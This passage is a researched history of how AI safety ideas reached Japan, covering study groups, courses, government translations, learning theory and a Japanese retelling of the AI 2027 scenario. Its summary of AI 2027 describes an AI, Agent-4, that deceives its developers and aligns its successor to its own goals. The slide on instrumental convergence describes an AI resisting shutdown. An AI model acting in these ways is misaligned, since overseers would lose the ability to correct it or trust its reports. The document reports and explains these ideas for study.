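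Hori starts with the basics, explaining that a computer learns from questions paired with correct answers. A later slide covers instrumental convergence, the argument that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things. Hori's example is an AI whose goal is to cure cancer. It needs resources for research and cannot cure anyone if people switch it off, so getting resources and staying on both serve its goal. The slide then extends this reasoning to most goals, so a student could see why an apparently harmless goal might cause trouble.

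The heading is less successful. Hori translates "instrumental convergence" as 機械的収束, which means "mechanical convergence" and suggests machinery. Readers who know the English term can understand the heading from the English in brackets, and the example makes the idea clear anyway. Hori also invited corrections. A classroom teacher could have explained the word in a sentence, but someone who searched for the heading online would have found little.

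Universities were starting to teach the subject too. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) surveyed publicly described courses and found that Japanese ones mostly covered ethics and general knowledge of AI. Few taught students to test a system for failures and plan remedies. Tan and colleagues designed a graduate course at a Japanese science and engineering university that met once a week for three and a half hours, over seven weeks. In 2024 it had 35 students, five times the usual attendance at AI Safety Tokyo.

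The course moved from basic machine learning to generative models and then to alignment, including the difference between giving a system the wrong goal and having it learn the wrong one. Outside speakers covered how to build a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Students did no programming. Each team chose a risk, worked out how to test for it and proposed ways to reduce it. One team's project later became a workshop paper at ICLR. Of the 19 students who answered a survey afterwards, 84% were satisfied with the course.

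AI Safety Tokyo may have influenced the course. Two of the course's designers worked at the Shibaura Institute of Technology, where Rogers had lectured on the mathematics of language models, and the name Van Nguyen appears among both the study group's members and the paper's authors. The university opened the course to exchange students, so it was probably taught in English, in which case it does not contradict ALIGN's claim.

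BlueDot does not seem to have published a Japanese edition. In 2026 Koskinen mentioned translations and help with BlueDot courses among the activities of small volunteer groups with about 25 part-time members in total. Japanese participants in those courses may have had a facilitator who could explain the English readings in Japanese.

### One talk from English posts to Japanese slides

Hayashi's talk of 7 June 2025 is an adaptation whose sources include at least five LessWrong posts from 2023, a 2025 conference paper and Watanabe's 2009 book on learning theory. Liam Carroll wrote two of the posts to introduce Watanabe's theory to alignment researchers. Hayashi therefore used an English explanation of a Japanese mathematician's work to explain that work in Japanese.

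Hayashi first addresses the listeners' position, arguing that only companies around San Francisco and between Beijing and Shanghai are really trying to build human-level AI, and that researchers elsewhere will therefore have to move into newer fields such as safety. As an example, Hayashi cites a British programme on safeguards for AI, giving its budget in yen (about 11 billion), whereas EA Japan's exercise on charities had left its sums in dollars.

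Hayashi then answers the worry that nobody outside those companies could contribute, pointing out that OpenAI had invited outside researchers to test its o3 model before release and relied on independent organisations' work when it considered possible dangers. Hayashi also asks whose interests alignment will serve, and expects the United States and China to put their own first. In 2023, a member of AI Safety Tokyo had complained that nobody explained why Anglo-American views on AI were relevant to Japan. This introduction tries to explain that, in the place where Cotra's essay uses the analogy of a child who inherits a company.

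A neural network has a huge number of adjustable parameters, and its "loss" measures how badly it performs with a given setting of them. To explain the mathematics, Hayashi then asks listeners to imagine the loss as a landscape of hills and valleys filling with water. As the water rises above the lowest point, it covers a growing volume of parameter settings. The image comes from a post by Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden.

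Watanabe's theory describes how that volume depends on the water level. As the level ε approaches zero, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. In a "regular" model with d parameters, where only one setting is best, λ equals d/2. Neural networks are "singular", meaning that many settings can be equally good, and λ can be far smaller. A small λ also means that the model's expected error on new data falls faster with more training examples.

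Hoogland and van Wingerden presented this quantity as a measure of a model's complexity. Hayashi describes it as expressing performance, "a kind of cleverness" (ある種の"賢さ"). This is defensible, because λ governs how well a model generalises, and it is easier to remember. But a beginner could wrongly infer from it that a cleverer model has a higher coefficient, when lower coefficients go with smaller errors. A translator would have had to keep the word "complexity", and the beginner might then have missed why the quantity mattered.

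The rest of the talk covers Hayashi's own concern and Taniguchi's theory of shared beliefs. Hayashi's concern is that making an AI agent more capable may require giving it more autonomy and so make it less obedient. About three months earlier, Hayashi had presented the research behind this concern to AI Safety Tokyo in English, in a session on a new paper written with Takahashi. The June talk was much broader than that discussion of one paper, starting with foreign work and ending with a Japanese theory.

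The slides preserve Hayashi's choice and order of material but only some of the explanation. Several consist of a diagram, a citation and a few labels. Hayashi may have warned the audience aloud about the meaning of "cleverness", and somebody may have asked about it.

### The ARENA curriculum in Tokyo

ARENA is a curriculum of programming exercises designed to teach future alignment researchers to write code for experiments, a skill that discussing interpretability does not teach. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) brought it to Tokyo in 2026. TARA is a free part-time programme for people in the Asia-Pacific region who can already program well and cannot move abroad or leave their jobs.

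*Announcing TARA* describes the first 2026 round, which ran from 7 March to 13 June. Participants met in their own city every Saturday for 14 weeks. They wrote and reviewed code in pairs, covering transformers, interpretability, reinforcement learning and model testing, and finished with a project. *Technical Alignment Research Accelerator* lists Tokyo among seven possible locations, and Koskinen confirms that the curriculum ran in Japan.

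TARA does not state its teaching language, but it was almost certainly English. Each teaching assistant worked online with about 26 people across two cities, so a class in Tokyo would normally have shared its assistant with a class in another country. Koskinen gives low public awareness and a lack of English-speaking student groups as TARA Tokyo's main difficulties. The organisers might describe the problem differently, but Koskinen's account makes sense for a programme that began in Melbourne and Sydney, where any student society could supply applicants.

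When the 2023 conference was announced, a commenter feared that using English would select Japan's best linguists over its best mathematicians. TARA is a good test of that fear because its exercises are in Python and depend little on prose. Someone with modest English could get through most of the written material with a browser's translation. Pair programming is harder because two people have to discuss a bug while looking at it, but two Japanese speakers in the same room could do this in Japanese if they both understood the teacher.

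Kidd had told ALIGN in 2024 that MATS had no scholars from Japan, and suggested running both AI Safety Fundamentals and ARENA in Japanese. Two years later people in Tokyo could take ARENA, though apparently still in English. Broeren (2026), in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, reports that of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom TARA tracked, 9 had found a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. Both 2025 classes were in Australia, so this is weak evidence about Tokyo, where such jobs are scarcer. Tokyo was again a possible location for the second round of 2026, depending on the number and quality of applicants.

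### What remains after a meeting

In spring 2025 Harold Godsoe led AI Safety Tokyo's session on *AI 2027*, and the announcement included a question about how likely members thought the scenario was. The group's record of the session, also titled *AI 2027*, contains the announcement and a two-paragraph summary of the scenario, credited to Claude. It doesn't include the members' answers, the one thing a reader could not get from the original scenario. Those answers would have been useful evidence of how people in Tokyo received such arguments.

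Anyone who reads Japanese and English can check a written translation and see, for example, where EA Japan's version of Todd's career review translated "safety" as "national security". If a seminar presenter made a similar mistake, a participant could have corrected it at once, but nobody can find it now. A translation also lets readers follow the whole argument at their own speed, including the parts that a presenter in a hurry would leave out, but they have nobody to answer their questions.

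Shared vocabulary also depends on written texts, and the Japanese terms have remained unsettled. EA Japan's term for existential risk was 存亡リスク. AI Safety Tokyo's bilingual notice, which probably appeared a few months earlier, uses 実存的リスク, whose adjective is associated with existentialist philosophy. ALIGN's notice for Duettmann's webinar uses 存在論的リスク, literally "ontological risk". Hayashi's slides contain two different translations of "mechanistic interpretability". People talking in person can clear this up in seconds, but someone searching for one of these terms will miss pages that use the others. EA Japan's translations were well placed to set a standard because they covered the subject at length, but they evidently had not done so by the time ALIGN's notice appeared 17 months later with a different term.

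Tan's webinar had only 22 listed attendees, but ALIGN's blog helped spread one of its ideas. In June 2024 Takahashi, ALIGN's chair, gave an international audience two definitions of alignment, one from a British government report and the other from Tan: building autonomous systems that "robustly act in our collective interests". The slide links Tan's definition to an ALIGN blog post whose address contains the date 18 May 2024 and the surname of Mari Izumikawa, the webinar's co-host. Within six weeks of that date, Takahashi was using the definition to argue for a broader view of the field.

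## Japanese material for officials and the public, 2024 to 2026

The study groups mostly reached people who were already curious about AI safety. From 2024, a government institute, a university laboratory and a few bloggers also produced Japanese material on AI risk for officials, companies and the general public, few of whom would have read LessWrong.

In an Ipsos survey cited in a Taipei Times opinion article (2026), a quarter of Japanese respondents felt anxious about AI's likely effect on their lives, the lowest share in 32 countries. About one in ten thought AI would make the future worse, compared with more than a third of Americans. The article attributes this partly to Japan's long history of working with machines. But people who are calm about AI's effect on their own jobs and daily lives may never have heard the argument that it could cause human extinction.

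### An American framework in Japanese

J-AISI, the government's AI safety institute, started by translating the American AI Risk Management Framework and its Playbook. It released the Japanese versions in July 2024, five months after its founding, according to J-AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). The framework comes from NIST, the US government's standards agency, and a company can follow it without taking a position on superintelligence. It divides AI risk management into four functions. An organisation sets rules and responsibilities (GOVERN), works out where a system will operate and what could go wrong (MAP), tests for those problems (MEASURE) and deals with them (MANAGE). The Japanese text of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2024) also recommends separating the people who build or use a model from those who check it.

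J-AISI checked the Japanese wording of the framework with the US government, including the Commerce and State Departments, so that both countries would share one settled interpretation. Tabassi's *AI Risk Management Framework* records the result as part of NIST's own publication series. Any official could have machine-translated the framework in a browser, but a company that wants to show a regulator it has followed a framework needs a version that the regulator accepts. The 2023 claim that machine translation already gave Japanese readers access was about introductory essays, for which an approximate version may be enough.

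The translators left the names of the four functions in English and wrote "trustworthy" phonetically, as トラストワージ. Newcomers learn little from these terms, but people who use them can be sure they are discussing the same document. Existential risk still had at least three Japanese names in early 2025.

In April and September 2024 J-AISI also released "crosswalks", which match the framework's terms and concepts with those of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. NIST had already compared its framework with other countries' guidelines and with international standards, so Japanese officials could now use the framework to relate their own rules to foreign ones. J-AISI based two guides on this comparison, one on evaluating AI systems and one on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The American framework clearly influenced Japanese guidance, but the translation contributed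 little to that influence, since work on the comparison had begun in January 2024 and the first part came out before the Japanese version of the framework.

The translation has found at least one reader outside government. In *I tried to understand NIST AI RMF (AI Risk Management Framework)*, Arahira (2026), a cloud consultant, describes starting to see the term in discussions of generative AI and wondering what the framework contained. Arahira then wrote an introduction that points readers to both the English original and J-AISI's Japanese version. By comparison, EA Japan's AI readings drew no comments on the EA Forum.

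### J-AISI's definition and the report it left in English

J-AISI's other accounts of foreign work in 2024 were also about the United States, and summarised American AI policy, American awareness of AI's security threats, and the risks AI posed to elections. A later study with an American research firm examined how US organisations, especially in finance, combine AI governance with cybersecurity. J-AISI passed the results on to Japanese ministries, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

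These subjects fit J-AISI's definition of AI safety as a state in which safety and fairness are maintained to reduce the social risks of using AI, including physical, psychological and economic risks. The definition also includes privacy protection, which prevents the misuse of personal data; security, which covers a system's vulnerabilities and outside attacks; and transparency, which means that people can verify the system and get suitable information about it. J-AISI kept this definition in both annual reports, and in July it still described its role as helping the public and private sectors promote the safe and secure use of AI (J-AISI, 2026).

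The definition starts from people using AI, and most of its parts are qualities that a company can check in a particular product. It does not exclude a takeover by AI, which would be a physical risk, but it suits NIST's framework very well and is a poor fit for Cotra's essay about AIs that behave well until they can pursue their own plans. The definition therefore probably made the framework an easy choice, although J-AISI gave a different reason, that people in many countries treated it as an important document on managing risk.

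The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is a better test of how much the definition matters. A hundred AI experts wrote it, including representatives nominated by a total of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, and it discusses loss of control as well as more familiar harms. J-AISI seems not to have translated it. Neither annual report mentions a Japanese version, and the items J-AISI listed between June 2025 and April 2026 are its own guides, tools and reports.

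South Korea's institute did translate the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) announced an official Korean version that March. The institute's own experts prepared it, paying particular attention to consistent terminology. They also added examples of Korean law and technology from members of a national consortium, which makes the Korean version partly an adaptation. By then Britain's institute had released the 2026 edition, which the Korean institute also planned to translate.

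J-AISI may have been short of staff. It had about 30 in March 2026, against about 200 at the British institute, and it blamed its recruitment problems partly on limits to civil servants' pay. The government's AI plan of December 2025 called for roughly doubling the staff immediately. J-AISI also provided English versions of its evaluation and red-teaming guides for foreign partners. It tried to reach Japanese readers too, but mainly with its own material. Its staff gave about 60 talks in Japan in the first year, and in March 2025 it released a leaflet and slides for people new to the guides.

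### The UN panel's report

The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI appeared in July 2026. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, had joined the panel that February and contributed to the report. His laboratory then prepared and supervised a Japanese translation.

The laboratory's notice, *Japanese Translation of the UN "Preliminary Report"* (2026), describes a broad survey of AI's opportunities and risks. The risks concern security, the environment, human rights, information and democracy, individual autonomy and the safety of children. The report also covers AI's economic effects, reliability, governance and likely development, and its uses in fields such as medicine and farming. The notice does not mention extinction or loss of control, though the panel may have discussed either under security or reliability.

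This translation avoids several weaknesses of EA Japan's readings. It came out within months of the English text, a well-known laboratory vouches for it, and a Japanese researcher had helped with the original. The laboratory warns that the translation is for reference only, not an official UN translation, and refers readers to the English wherever the two differ. An official could still mention it in a meeting without explaining where it came from.

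### *AI 2027* retold by a rabbit

General readers were more likely to encounter the takeover argument as a story. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario told largely month by month. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs that are increasingly good at AI research. By autumn 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, shows signs of working against the people in charge, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has a "race" ending, in which the committee keeps using Agent-4, and a "slowdown" ending, in which it pauses.

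Millions of people, including the US vice president, have read the AI 2027 scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Yet no authorised Japanese translation appears to exist, and the *About Us* page of AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, mentions no translation into any language. The situation in Chinese was similar. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found articles that seemed to draw directly on the English text, and only one full translation, which credited the model Gemini 2.5 and had 105 views.

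*AI 2027 Forecast Explained* (Usagi-san, 2025) retold the scenario for Japanese readers that same month on Zenn, a Japanese website used mainly by programmers, with a podcast version on YouTube. The narrator comments on events as a rabbit, which is what *usagi* means. The table compares this retelling with the original.

| Part of the scenario | *AI 2027* | Usagi-san's version |
|---|---|---|
| Events up to October 2027 | Told by period and then by month, with many figures | Keeps the order and many of the figures |
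| Uncertainty about 2027 | Progress could plausibly be about five times faster or slower | Omits the range |
| Evidence against Agent-4 | It lied about research that could have exposed it | A leaked memo and various worrying signs |
| Race ending | AI kills most people in mid-2030 | Stops in mid-2028, with everyone alive |
| Slowdown ending | Power ends up in very few hands | Stops in early 2028, with a safer AI |
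| Advice | None; the authors aim only to predict accurately | Suggests supporting a slowdown |

The retelling follows the original so closely up to the autumn of 2027 that it repeats an arithmetic error. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, and OpenBrain's new data centres allow 10^28. Both versions give the increase as 1,000 times, but it is 500 times. Usagi-san also keeps much of the material on alignment, including the central difficulty that OpenBrain can write down the values it wants but cannot check whether the AI has adopted them.

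The most important omission is Agent-4's plan. In AI Futures Project's summary of the original, OpenBrain's AIs realise that they need to align the next systems to themselves instead of to people. Usagi-san explains that Agent-4 cares about completing tasks and advancing AI, and treats other rules as a nuisance, like a chief executive who follows regulations only as far as necessary. Readers can tell that Agent-4 is hiding something and learn that it designs its successor, but not that it means the successor to serve its own goals. This version almost entirely omits the step from a wrong goal to a takeover, which was already the least supported part of EA Japan's readings.

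Usagi-san's main article also leaves out the deaths. It warns of a dark conclusion for civilisation and a possible loss of human control, which could describe many outcomes less severe than the near-extinction in the original's race ending. The omission may be only for lack of space, since Usagi-san links to a separate article on each ending, and those may mention the deaths.

The Japanese version is more alarming than the English in one respect. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that their forecast is much less reliable after 2026, while Usagi-san presents superintelligence by the end of 2027 as their prediction and stresses that it rests on real trends. Usagi-san does include their comparison with predicting a better chess player's moves, and ends by calling the scenario one possible future. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year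 for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The April article predates this note, so people who find it now may take the date too seriously.

Usagi-san's own additions are mostly helpful. The example of an AI that digs up the whole lawn when someone asks for help with a hole is an easy introduction to alignment, and a translator could not have added it. The closing advice is to follow the subject, support companies and policies that put safety first, and learn to adapt, but neither the advice nor the plot mentions Japan.

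In July 2026 the same team published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Hamamoto explained it that month in *What Is AI 2040?*, written for the Japanese company TIMEWELL. The piece defines superintelligence immediately and includes the odds the team gave. The opening describes *AI 2027* as a forecast of a race that could get out of control, again without mentioning any deaths.

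### AGI Hub and the unpaid translators

Among the organisations Koskinen named in 2026, only AGI Hub focuses on talking to the general public about existential risk. It has four board members and $1,250 a month ($15,000 a year) to pay one employee, less than 40% of the average salary Koskinen gives for a mid-career researcher in Japan. It would like to hire the rest of the board. Koskinen does not list its publications or estimate its audience.

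The small volunteer groups that translate AI alignment writing into Japanese have almost no budget. Many want to hold larger and more frequent events but lack the time to publicize them. Their members' skill in Japanese and English also varies widely.

Koskinen spent about 120 hours on these finances and estimated that Japanese AI safety groups, excluding J-AISI, needed another $2.1 million to increase full-time jobs in 2027 from 2.5 to 44. Koskinen is a director of AI Safety Tokyo, one of the groups that would benefit, and describes the figures as an interested party's estimates. The figures are roughly consistent with one another. At Koskinen's figure of $60,000 for a year's employment, 41.5 extra jobs would cost about $2.5 million, and the difference could come from cheaper staff or people who start partway through the year. It is harder to judge whether the groups could find that many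 suitable people, and Koskinen's confidence that they could rests largely on personal contacts.

Translation would need very little of the $2.1 million. An average grant from Open Philanthropy's discontinued part-time grants would equal roughly 1% of the gap. But small sums are hard to get. Koskinen reports that winning a Western grant can take 50 to 200 hours, and that visa, tax or banking rules prevent some people in Japan from accepting foreign money. People close to Koskinen made 20 to 25 applications in 2026, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. A volunteer could easily spend longer applying than translating the essay. Koskinen proposes a Japanese nonprofit that would apply to foreign funders on everyone's behalf and share out the money.

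### A shortage of what?

Koskinen's claim that decision-makers lack material in Japanese is hard to accept if it refers to AI risk in general. An official who reads only Japanese can consult NIST's framework and Playbook, the business guidelines, J-AISI's guides and surveys, and now the UN panel's report. In October 2025 J-AISI also released a study of the threats AI poses to society, which went beyond the direct effects on users covered in its earlier guide.

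Koskinen's claim is much stronger for material on catastrophic risk. Koskinen probably had this kind of material in mind, because the claim comes straight after a remark that existential risks are almost unheard of among politicians and the public. Some does exist, including EA Japan's readings and the explainers of *AI 2027*, but an official can hardly cite an anonymous translation of a 2018 news article or an explainer featuring a rabbit. There seems to be no up-to-date account of loss of control in Japanese from an institution that officials already trust.

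Even this narrower claim needs better evidence. Koskinen had talked to about a third of Japan's AI safety community, but does not say how many decision-makers were asked or what they had already read. Some may have said they wanted more material to be polite to an enthusiast.

J-AISI is not short of money; Koskinen puts its latest supplementary budget at $56 million. Koskinen thinks the institute's parent ministry mainly wants to attract investment in AI, which would give J-AISI little reason to publicise the most frightening risks. Koskinen is an outsider, but had spoken to people at the institute. A Japanese edition of the International AI Safety Report would require J-AISI to address these risks officially, but other governments have already backed the report, and Korea's institute has shown that such an institute can translate it.

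## What Japanese researchers came to work on, and whether translation explains it

In June 2024 Takahashi presented a map of alignment research that gave as much room to society as to individual AI systems. Area (a) covers making today's models do what developers and users want without causing harm, and area (c) covers controlling future models that are more capable and act more independently. Area (b) is about a harmonious society of people and present-day AI, and area (d) is about one that also includes artificial general intelligence. Takahashi regarded (a) as alignment in the narrow sense and wanted a broader definition because AI keeps changing and does not work in isolation.

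The map includes methods that any English introduction would cover, such as red teaming and training on human feedback, but also artificial life, artificial consciousness and collective intelligence, which few would mention. Takahashi placed five projects by ALIGN's members on the map. The areas in the table are inferred from each project's subject.

| Project | Researchers | Status in June 2024 | Likely area |
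|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios for future machine intelligence | Takahashi | Published in 2018 | (d) |
| Interpreting transformers with singular learning theory | Hayashi and others | Under review | (a) and (c) |
| A universal theory of consciousness | Kanai and Fujisawa | Preprint | (c) |
| Post-singularity symbiosis | Yamakawa | Newly proposed | (d) |
| Stability of systems of people, AI and superintelligence | Hayashi and Yamakawa | In preparation | (d) |

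Only one of the five papers looks inside a kind of model that companies already sell. If EA Japan's readings had guided the choice of topics, the papers would probably be about AIs that deceive their trainers, or about AI policy. The work on a theory of consciousness is easier to explain by the researchers' jobs, since Kanai runs a neuroscience company and Fujisawa works there.

### Takahashi's scenarios of 2018

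The oldest project began before the translators started work. Takahashi presented it in Japanese at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) in June 2018, and the society's journal published a revised version that November. The English version, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), was the first translation in this part of the history and appeared five months before EA Japan began uploading its course.

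Takahashi distinguishes four long-term outcomes. In the singleton scenario, one superintelligence gains an advantage that no opponent can effectively counter. In the multipolar scenario, treaties or other outside pressures prevent this, at least for a while. The ecosystem scenario has many interdependent AIs that nobody can switch off, because people rely on them as they rely on power grids. In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to act without human instructions.

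Takahashi then looked for constraints that would decide between these outcomes. Some are physical, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information and the time that light takes to cross a large computer. Another is the difficulty of prediction. To dominate its rivals, an AI must predict what they will do before they do it. For many problems, the computation needed grows exponentially with problem size, so even a large increase in computing power brings only a small improvement in prediction. Takahashi concluded that a slight lead would not normally be enough for domination, but allowed that an AI with a lucky temporary lead might make it permanent before the others caught up.

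The singleton and the idea of a decisive advantage come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Takahashi credits the account of an unpredictable AI ecosystem to a 2017 work by Yamakawa. English writing on superintelligence had therefore reached at least two future directors of ALIGN, or people close to them, well before Open Philanthropy advertised for translators. A commercial publisher released Bostrom's book in Japanese in 2017, so translation may have helped a little even then, though Takahashi cites the English original.

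### Watanabe's theory and its free energy formula

Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at RIKEN, developed singular learning theory for models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can be equally good. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, only the product matters, so doubling *a* and halving *b* doesn't change the output. Classical statistics assumes a single best setting, with the plausible settings forming a bell curve around it as data accumulate.

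The theory's central result, as Watanabe (2024) explains in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, is a formula for a model's free energy. To calculate the free energy, one takes the probability that each parameter setting gives to the observed data, averages over all settings according to how plausible they seemed beforehand, and takes minus the logarithm. A lower free energy means that the model as a whole accounts better for the data. With many examples, it is approximately

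F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here n is the number of examples and L is the lowest average loss per example that any setting achieves. The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the allowed loss gets closer to L. The multiplicity m is a correction to that volume, explained below. The first term measures how well the model fits, and the other two are the penalty for its complexity. The logarithms are natural, and the formula omits a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

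Suppose the correct output of the tiny network is always zero. Its excess loss (the loss above the minimum) is then K(a,b) = a²b², up to a constant factor. This is zero whenever *a* or *b* is zero, so the best settings form a cross. In a regular model with two parameters, the excess loss might instead be a² + b², which is zero at a single point.

Watanabe finds λ by changing coordinates until the excess loss is a product of even powers. A coordinate that appears to the power 2k contributes (h + 1)/(2k), where h measures how much the change of coordinates stretches or shrinks the volume there. The smallest contribution is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The function a²b² is already a product, so h = 0 and k = 1 for both coordinates. Each contributes 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the regular model, substituting *b* = *as* turns a² + b² into a²(1 + s²) and multiplies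 the volume by *a*. For *a*, h and k are both 1, so λ = 1, and m = 1 because no other coordinate ties with it.

| Number of examples | Complexity cost, a²b² | Complexity cost, a² + b² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 | 13.8 |

Both models have two parameters, but the singular model has a much smaller complexity penalty because more of its possible settings are good. If *a* and *b* can each lie between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of the singular model's settings have an excess loss below 0.0001, compared with 0.008% for the regular model. At 10,000 examples, the difference of 6.8 in free energy makes the data roughly 900 times more probable under the singular model, provided that both fit equally well. The omitted remainder could change that figure substantially, but the difference in free energy still grows with the number of examples.

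The formula also predicts sudden changes. Suppose one region of settings has λ = 1 but a loss 0.001 above the minimum, while another reaches the minimum but has λ = 5. Ignoring multiplicities, the first region has the lower free energy until there are about 43,000 examples, because the second region's extra complexity raises its free energy by more than its greater accuracy lowers it. After that, the most plausible settings jump to the second region in what Watanabe calls a phase transition.

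Watanabe connects these results to alignment, meaning that an AI works as its designer intended. When parameters have no fixed role, inspecting them cannot show whether a network has learned what the designer intended. The jumps also make it hard to tell whether training is going wrong. Both problems are mathematical versions of the worry that a network may behave well for the wrong reasons. However, the theory assumes Bayesian learning, and engineers train networks differently.

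### From Tokyo to Melbourne and back

Watanabe wrote the main book on this theory, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), in English, so foreign readers did not need a translator. They still took a long time to connect the theory with alignment. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, describes looking for a mathematical way to understand deep learning. On first opening the book, Murfet thought the idea could not be true and put it away. Almost nobody was working on the theory apart from Watanabe's students and collaborators, mostly in Japan.

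Then Alexander Oldenziel emailed Murfet to ask how the theory could apply to alignment. Murfet at first answered that it was probably no use. Reading more about alignment changed Murfet's mind, and by mid-2023 Murfet had sketched an analogy with developmental biology, in which researchers might follow how structures form in a network during training, much as biologists follow the growth of an embryo. Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others developed this into a research programme called developmental interpretability.

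From June 2023, LessWrong readers could learn the theory from explainers by Liam Carroll. The site's topic page, *Singular Learning Theory*, lists them with dates of 16, 18 and 20 June. Carroll's introduction, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, says AI researchers had largely overlooked Watanabe's work, probably because the mathematics is so technical. A two-week meeting on the theory and alignment began in California on 19 June. The organisers streamed the first week of lectures, according to *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023).

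Within a year, Hayashi and colleagues had submitted a paper on a closely related idea. Takahashi's 2024 slides describe the plan to track the learning coefficient at each step of training to find out when a transformer learns structure in its data, and what structure it learns. In a Japanese talk in June 2025, Hayashi drew on the LessWrong explainers and Watanabe's book, and also cited the programme for developmental interpretability. This is good evidence that forum writing influenced a Japanese researcher. Hayashi could have learned the mathematics from Watanabe's work alone, but the plan to use it to monitor a network's development very probably came from the English posts.

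Translation into Japanese does not seem to have contributed to Hayashi's work on Watanabe's theory. None of EA Japan's eight AI texts covers the theory, and Hayashi had presented a paper to AI Safety Tokyo in English, so clearly did not need a translation. Hayashi's previous interests probably mattered more. Hayashi specialises in physics and machine learning, and the theory uses the mathematics of statistical physics.

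Those interests may also explain why the 2025 talk turned from Watanabe to collective predictive coding, Taniguchi's theory of how groups form shared beliefs. Taniguchi treats this as a kind of Bayesian inference spread across many individuals. Researchers in that tradition minimise a variational free energy, an upper bound on the quantity in Watanabe's formula. Hayashi and Yamakawa planned to use collective predictive coding to find out whether a mixed system of people, AIs and superintelligences could be stable. A physicist would find the step from one theory to the other fairly natural, but nothing in the translated readings suggests it.

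Watanabe's case is different. Watanabe's 2024 review has a section on alignment that cites the new work on developing networks, so ideas from abroad had reached the theory's founder. But there is no visible change of research topic, as Watanabe still studies the same quantities and has only added a use for them. Watanabe also had little need for Japanese translations, having already written a mathematics textbook in English.

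Most of the later development has taken place abroad. By 2024 Murfet had found distinct stages of development in language models with about three million parameters, but did not know whether they mattered in very large ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists developmental interpretability among the main attempts to explain how networks learn. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026) applied the two together to models several hundred times larger than Murfet's. Its funders include American science and defence agencies, Amazon, Google and the Japanese company NEC. The mathematics came from Japan, but ALIGN, whose budget was nearly zero by 2026, could not have paid for experiments on that scale.

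### Interpretability at the 2025 JSAI conference

Mechanistic interpretability has spread more widely among Japanese researchers. The JSAI's annual conference included a 100-minute session on it on 29 May 2025, with five papers. The four organisers were Ryota Takatsuki of ALIGN and the University of Tokyo, Gouki Minegishi of the University of Tokyo, Yosuke Miyanishi of the internet company CyberAgent and the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and Yu Takagi of the National Institute of Informatics. The ALIGN network helped to organise the session, but only two of the five papers had authors from ALIGN.

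The opening paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Aoki, Takatsuki and Minegishi, 2025), was a survey in Japanese. According to its abstract, interest in the field had grown with large language models because people wanted AI to be safe and reliable, but researchers were each using their own concepts and methods, and even the word "mechanistic" had no clear definition. The survey was meant to organise the field for a Japanese audience, and its keywords included "AI alignment".

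The slides for the talk begin with a model that completes the sentence "The capital of Japan is". An observer sees only numbers passing through the network. The aim is to recover something like a short computer program that looks up "Japan" in a table of countries and finds "Tokyo". The presenters compared this with reverse engineering, where a programmer reconstructs readable code from a finished product.

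Aoki and colleagues then separated this approach from two older ones. Some methods treat the model as a closed box and estimate how much each part of the input affected the answer. Others start with a concept that people have chosen, such as "dog", and look for it inside the model. Mechanistic work starts from the model's parts and tries to establish which of them cause the result. The presenters also warned that an experiment can make an important component look useless, because when a researcher disables one part of a language model, another part sometimes takes over its function. They added that more capable models may develop concepts that people do not have.

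The slides trace the field to a series of articles by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021 and a later series from Anthropic, both in English. The presenters considered culture part of what defines the field, noting that people often discuss the field in connection with alignment and publish their results on blogs. A Japanese researcher who wanted to follow it closely therefore had to read English posts as well as papers. However, the two series appeared on research websites, not on LessWrong or the other forums, and EA Japan did not translate them.

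The other ALIGN paper, *Towards Reverse-engineering the Kanizsa Illusion*, began with a question from neuroscience. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see the edges of a triangle that isn't drawn, because three discs with wedges cut out of them suggest its corners. Scientists have linked such edges to the brain's predictions of what it will see. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) found the same illusion in vision transformers, which pass information in one direction only. They used an image-generating model to follow how the network's predictions changed from layer to layer, and hoped to learn about biological vision from the result.

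Three of that paper's four authors worked at Araya, Kanai's neuroscience company, which is enough to explain why they studied an illusion. Foreign contact probably helped too. The fourth author, Sonia Joseph, was at Mila and McGill University in Montreal, and Araya had hired at least one alignment researcher after the March 2023 conference, though it is unknown whether that person was one of the authors. The team used a technique from alignment research to study an optical illusion, which shows how loosely a method can be connected to its original purpose.

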